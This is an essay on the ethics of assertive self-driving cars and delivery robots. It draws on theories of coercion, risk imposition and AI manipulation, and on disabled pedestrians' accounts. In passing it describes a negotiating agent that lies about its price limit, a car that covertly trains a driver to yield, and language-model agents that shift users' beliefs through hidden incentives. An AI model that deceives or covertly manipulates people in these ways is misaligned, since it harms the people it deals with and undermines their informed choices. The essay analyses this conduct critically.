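A simplified version of Robert Nozick's account of coercion is too broad to show that a vehicle that might not stop coerces the pedestrians it meets. Nozick's 1969 article began the modern debate about coercion. In the simplified version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, one party coerces another by announcing that it will make some action worse for them, if they believe this and hold back at least partly because of it. The experimental vehicle that chose at random whether to slow down for pedestrians seems to fit, if its approach counts as the announcement. But so does a lorry driver who sounds the horn while crossing on a green light, and few people would call that coercion.

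Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off than normal, and Kiener explains in *Coercion* that "normal" can mean what usually happens or what morality requires. Nozick imagined an owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does what he asks. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat the slave.

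The choice of baseline matters for a fleet because a company with enough cars could make its own pressure normal. If most cars on a street stopped for nobody, a car that stopped for some people would look generous by the usual standard. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the person receiving the proposal prefers. Applying this to every case would go too far, because pedestrians might prefer that all cars always stop for them, and any car that took its turn would then be coercing them. Wertheimer's moral baseline works better. He counts a proposal as coercive if it would make people worse off than they ought to be, often by violating their rights, and leaves them no reasonable choice but to give in.

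By that test, whether taking the concession is wrong depends on what the vehicle threatens to do. A pedestrian who steps out against a red light has given up any claim to go first, but not the right to stay alive, so a vehicle may insist on its turn but may not threaten to hit anyone. The same limit on threats applies in a gap between parked vans, where nobody has priority. A robot that will not stop for an oncoming driver is coercing that driver, even if it is honest about what it will do. A robot that stops in the gap and refuses to reverse is only being stubborn, because it isn't threatening to hit anyone.

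Most philosophers use "coerce" only for threats that succeed. Three volunteers in the pedestrian experiment deliberately tested whether the operator would stop the vehicle, so by this definition it didn't coerce them, though it may have coerced a more nervous volunteer by doing the same thing. It makes more sense for a regulator to judge the technique than to wait and see who gives in. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, criticises the whole tradition that followed Nozick for defining coercion by pressure on the will. As Kiener summarises Anderson's alternative, one party coerces another by using a large difference in power to limit what they can do. A heavy car may then coerce people even when it has priority, as a police officer does in ordering someone to drop a gun. The remaining question is whether the coercion is justified.

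Hard bargaining usually passes all these tests. A buyer who refuses to pay more leaves the seller no worse off than if there had been no buyer. David Zimmerman makes an exception for a buyer who has also blocked the seller's better options, like an employer on an island who offers starvation wages and stops people from building boats to leave. A large company would be doing something similar if it kept a small supplier from selling to anyone else, then sent an agent to negotiate.

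### Danger imposed for someone else's benefit

A car can create danger without threatening anyone. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a presumption that people have a right not to have others expose them to risk, and asks what could override it. Risk analysts often answer that a risk is acceptable if the total benefits outweigh the total risks. Suppose a fleet of cars doesn't yield in a million conflicts, saving its passengers five seconds each time but injuring one extra pedestrian overall. By the analysts' standard, this is acceptable if the total of about 1,389 hours saved is worth more than the injury, even though the passengers get the benefit and the pedestrian suffers the harm.

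Hansson thinks this treats people as mere carriers of gains and losses. But a rule that each risk must benefit the person who bears it would end all car traffic, since a stranger's driving doesn't benefit the people it endangers. Hansson therefore judges the benefit across the whole system. If everyone may drive, each person bears some risk from others and gains the freedom to drive too. People can also exchange different risks, as when two people each live near a factory that makes products the other uses. Hansson also requires the system to be fair, because a society could expose its poorest workers to great danger while leaving them only slightly better off than they would be outside it. The final rule allows a risk only as part of an equitable system that works to the advantage of the person exposed.

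Waymo does quite well by this rule. Its cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, so even a pedestrian who never rides in one is probably safer with them around. But much of that safety comes from the cars' sensors and brakes, and pedestrians could have had it without the more assertive driving style, which mainly saves passengers time.

Waymo could answer that if the cars were slower, fewer people would choose them over human drivers, and the streets would be more dangerous. Lundgren, Hansson and Belin (2021), in *Self-Driving Vehicles*, make the related point that too little tolerance for accidents may delay systems that would greatly reduce risk. Waymo's argument is fair, but the company would have to show that its new passengers used to travel in riskier cars and not by bus.

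Some people may also accept such risks willingly. In a representative German survey by Krügel and co-authors, participants were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users. But that generosity is not consent to a risk that a company imposes for profit. Rogers, Entwistle and Carter (2019), in *Risk, Overdiagnosis and Ethical Justifications*, note that Hansson's approach also considers whether people accept a risk and how much they can influence it. Pedestrians have no influence over a robotaxi's settings.

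### Pressure in the open and in disguise

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation by AI in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has "intent" in this sense if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will serve some objective, whether or not it has a mind. The table applies the four terms to the car that cuts in and to the car in the toy example that met the same driver on 12 mornings.

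| | Car that merges in front of a driver | Car that waits some mornings to keep a driver yielding |
|---|---|---|
| **Incentive:** does changing the person's behaviour raise the car's reward? | Yes | Yes |
| **Intent:** does the car plan for this effect? | Yes | Yes |
| **Covertness:** is the person unaware of how the car is trying to change their behaviour? | Largely aware | Unaware |
| **Harm:** is the person worse off? | Has to brake and loses space | Gives up the gap on 8 mornings out of 12 |

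Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. By that standard, an openly pushy car doesn't manipulate anyone. A patient car is a better candidate, because the driver may take its waiting for politeness. They also point out that a system that plans over a longer period has more opportunities to manipulate.

They add that people who know about an influence and don't accept it are victims of coercion instead, but this is too broad. A driver who waits grudgingly for a car that arrived first knows what is going on, and making them respect the car's turn isn't coercion.

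Carroll and colleagues leave open how much an AI must hide for its behavior to count as covert. If any hidden calculation were enough, nearly everything a machine does would be covert. A more useful test is whether the person would respond differently if they knew what was hidden. When a car cuts in, the driver behind can't see the calculation that predicted they would brake, but most drivers would still brake if they knew about it. An unpredictable car that always backs down in the end does depend on concealment, because drivers who learned this would stop yielding to it.

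In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, the car blocks a driver by going slowly on purpose, and the driver never learns that this was deliberate. But the car does this to steer the driver into a faster lane, so if this is manipulation at all, it is for the driver's own good. Carroll and colleagues note that even helpful influence of this kind can override people's own reasoning. Telling the driver that the next lane was clear would have served the same purpose.

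Language models have far more scope for covert influence than cars do. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which agents with hidden incentives measurably changed people's beliefs during everyday conversations about advice. But *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) warns against tying manipulation too closely to covertness, which it considers a good but sometimes misleading proxy. An agent that tells an anxious seller it will keep asking until they give in exploits their anxiety without hiding anything.

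### The case for letting machines press on

Many people who accept all this would still let machines be assertive. Human drivers edge out, close gaps and stare each other down every day, and nobody proposes banning it. A robotaxi that edges forward will usually stop in time, while a tired or angry driver may not. Replacing a pushy human with an equally pushy but safer machine therefore leaves the cautious person better off.

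That last point is right, so the complaint against assertive machines must be that their designers could easily do better, not that the machines are worse than what they replace. A company can change a setting overnight, whereas no one can retrain millions of drivers to be considerate. We also tolerate pushy drivers partly because stopping them would take a police officer at every junction. A company that decides how all its cars behave is much easier to supervise.

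Supporters of assertive machines can reply that someone has to go first. A car that never pushes ahead gets stuck in crowds, and people take advantage of it, as they did on the one-lane bridge. The car can solve this by insisting on its turn where a rule sets the order, but there may be no rule for a gap between two parked vans. A nervous driver may wait there indefinitely, and if the car waits too, neither gets through.

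In that situation the car should go, because accepting a concession is different from extracting one. A car that stops early, gives the other driver a real chance to move and sets off only when they don't has frightened nobody. Bold drivers will take advantage of the pause and delay the car's passengers, who have as much right to their time as anyone. That is why the car shouldn't yield every time.

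Saving time is a weaker reason for a robotaxi to press on than it seems, because when two parties want the same gap, one of them waits whoever goes first. In the original game, going first was worth 1 and waiting −1, so the total was zero either way. Passengers value the seconds they save, which add up to thousands of hours across a fleet, but pressing on saves time overall only if the two parties would otherwise have blocked each other, or if more people are waiting on the robotaxi's side. A company could reasonably argue that a robotaxi with four passengers should go before a car with one person in it. By the same reasoning, the robotaxi should give way to buses and, when empty, to nearly everyone.

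### People who cannot push back

A human driver who forces their way through a junction makes the decision, gets the benefit and shares the danger. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, recommends sorting people into these three roles (decision-maker, beneficiary and risk-exposed) and then looking for ethically problematic combinations. With an empty robotaxi, the company decides and benefits. It can lose money and its permit after a crash, but the pedestrian in front of the car bears the physical danger.

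A fleet also puts the same people at the same disadvantage everywhere. Someone who waits an extra five seconds at ten crossings a day loses about five hours a year. With human drivers, various rude ones might have taken that time by chance, and considerate ones would have given some of it back. If one company's cars make up most of the traffic, a single setting determines whether that person waits at every crossing. Some philosophers call exploitation structural when a system's rules limit disadvantaged people's options to the benefit of the more powerful. That concept describes this pattern better than an account of any single encounter would.

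Evidence about how disabled people fare around robots comes mostly from their own accounts. Girma (2020), who uses a guide dog, hoped a delivery robot would recognise a pedestrian and roll away, but it stopped about a foot from the dog's nose and stayed there. Girma also recounts how Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing a busy four-lane street and found a delivery robot on the kerb ramp she needed. Afraid of staying in the road any longer, she climbed the kerb beside it in a panic.

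These robots had stopped, which most planners treat as cautious, yet Ackerman had to find another route. Yielding to a wheelchair user means getting out of the way, and a robot that freezes on a ramp blocks it just as one that pushes through does. A requirement that machines always stop for people would therefore not have protected either woman.

In Britain, Living Streets' *Keep our pavements safe for all* quotes a wheelchair user about to start university who spends much of her time planning routes in advance but cannot find out where robots operate. It also says that the robots can cause conflict between visually impaired people and their guide dogs. Living Streets is campaigning on the issue, so it would naturally choose accounts that support its case. These accounts show that the problem exists but not how common it is, and they provide little evidence about people who are anxious or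 merely slow. To fill those gaps, someone would have to measure how long different groups wait.

Assertive machines also discourage caution. Careful people lose time and space that bold people keep, so anyone who can become bolder has a reason to do so, and the roads become more dangerous for everybody. People who can't run or judge a car's speed by sight don't have the option of becoming bolder.

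Requiring machines to be especially generous to people who seem cautious would give people a reason to look cautious. A bold driver could hesitate for a moment and be waved through. Ferguson has raised a similar objection to theories of exploitation: if we must give better terms to anyone in trouble, people have less reason to stay out of it. The risk of pretence is not a reason to ignore a wheelchair, which few people would use as a trick. But for ordinary differences in nerve, a machine should aim to take no more from a timid person than from a bold one.

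### The cases compared

For some of the cases, the table shows whose turn it was, who was in danger, whether the person could tell what was happening, and who gained.

| Case | Whose turn? | Who bore the danger? | Could the person tell? | Who gained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car merges so that the driver behind brakes | The driver's, who was already in the lane | The driver, and any passengers in the car | Saw the merge, but not the prediction behind it | The merging car's passengers |
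| Vehicle sometimes does not stop for pedestrians | Nobody's | Almost entirely the pedestrian | Knew it might not stop, but not when | The vehicle's passenger |
| Car on the one-lane bridge blocks a driver who bullied it | Sometimes the driver's | Nobody, as the driver lost only time and money | Mostly, because it honked | The car, if the driver stopped bullying it |
| Agent falsely says it can pay no more | Nobody's | Both sides, who could lose the sale | No | The buyer |
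| Waymo goes first after arriving first | The Waymo's | Hardly anyone | Yes | Its passengers and the queue behind |
| Waymo sets off before its turn | The other driver's | The other driver, and any passengers in the Waymo | Yes | The Waymo's passengers |

Whose turn it was matters most. When it was the machine's turn, the other three answers hardly matter unless the machine would hit someone rather than stop. Taking a person's turn openly doesn't excuse it, as with the Waymo that set off early in plain sight. The merging car is slightly different, because drivers in a lane don't have a right to all the road ahead of them and sometimes ought to let others in. It is wrong because it takes too much room, and takes the most from drivers who brake most readily.

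The other questions decide the cases where it is nobody's turn. The vehicle that might not stop does badly on them because the person in danger was not the one who gained. The bargaining agent put nobody in danger, and an honest low offer would have been acceptable. But it was wrong to lie, because the lie deprived the seller of the information needed to decide whether to hold out.

### Four ways to limit the pressure

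**A floor on courtesy.** A fixed limit on how hard a merging car may make others brake would be easier to set than the weight in the courtesy term of Sun and colleagues. In the toy merge, a driver with caution k restores km/(1 + k) of the m units that the car takes, so a car that may cause at most 1 unit of braking can take no more than (1 + k)/k units:

| | Bolder driver (k = 1) | More cautious driver (k = 3) |
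|---|---|---|
| Taken with no limit | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| Taken if the car may cause at most 1 unit of braking | 2.00 | 1.33 |

The limit protects the cautious driver without changing anything for the bolder one, and the car can follow it without detecting how anyone feels. A few drivers might brake sharply to keep cars out, but they would slow themselves down too. A larger gap is that the rule covers only people who brake, so it doesn't protect someone who never dares to set off from a junction.

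**Pushing back only after a violation** suits machines that people bully, and if the car only delays people, it threatens nobody's safety. The approach doesn't apply where there is no rule to violate. A simple program might also mistake a wheelchair user who needs longer to clear a narrow street for a prankster blocking the way, so the car should never do more than stay put.

**Turn-taking.** Where nobody has priority, a car could randomly let the other party go first half of the time, stopping early enough for them to notice. It would not need to meet the same person twice. In 100 encounters, a timid driver would go first at least 50 times, compared with none against a car that always pressed on. A driver who never gives way could still go first all 100 times if the car always backed out. If the car stopped and held its position on its turns instead, the two would reach a standoff. The policy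 depends on people recognising their turn, and the experiments with automatic steering suggest that habits of turn-taking are fragile. But it is the only one of the four policies that directly settles who goes first when no rule does.

Telling people how a machine behaves, including its driving style, would expose influence that depends on concealment. Carroll and colleagues favour more transparency whether or not manipulation is defined as covert. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tests whether an interface that reveals an AI's manipulative tactics during a conversation reduces the change in the user's beliefs. A seller negotiating with a bluffing agent could use a similar interface.

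On the road, disclosure could easily backfire. A sticker that says "this car does not give way" would make the threat more effective, as the visible commitment of Schelling's truck driver does. If the sticker said that the car always gives way, people would be more likely to bully it, and a blind pedestrian couldn't read either sticker. Companies would do more good by giving regulators and researchers their records of who yielded to whom, and by telling the public where their robots operate, as the wheelchair user in Britain wanted.

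Someone still has to decide how much braking is too much and how long a car should wait. Hansson points out that if everyone affected had to consent, any resident could veto all the traffic in town. Reed Mobility (2023) describes a more workable proposal, in which self-driving cars would follow a mathematical statement of what society expects of them, and the communities where they operate would have a say in writing it. Companies and regulators should consult people who use wheelchairs or guide dogs, who know from experience where a stopped robot is still in the way.
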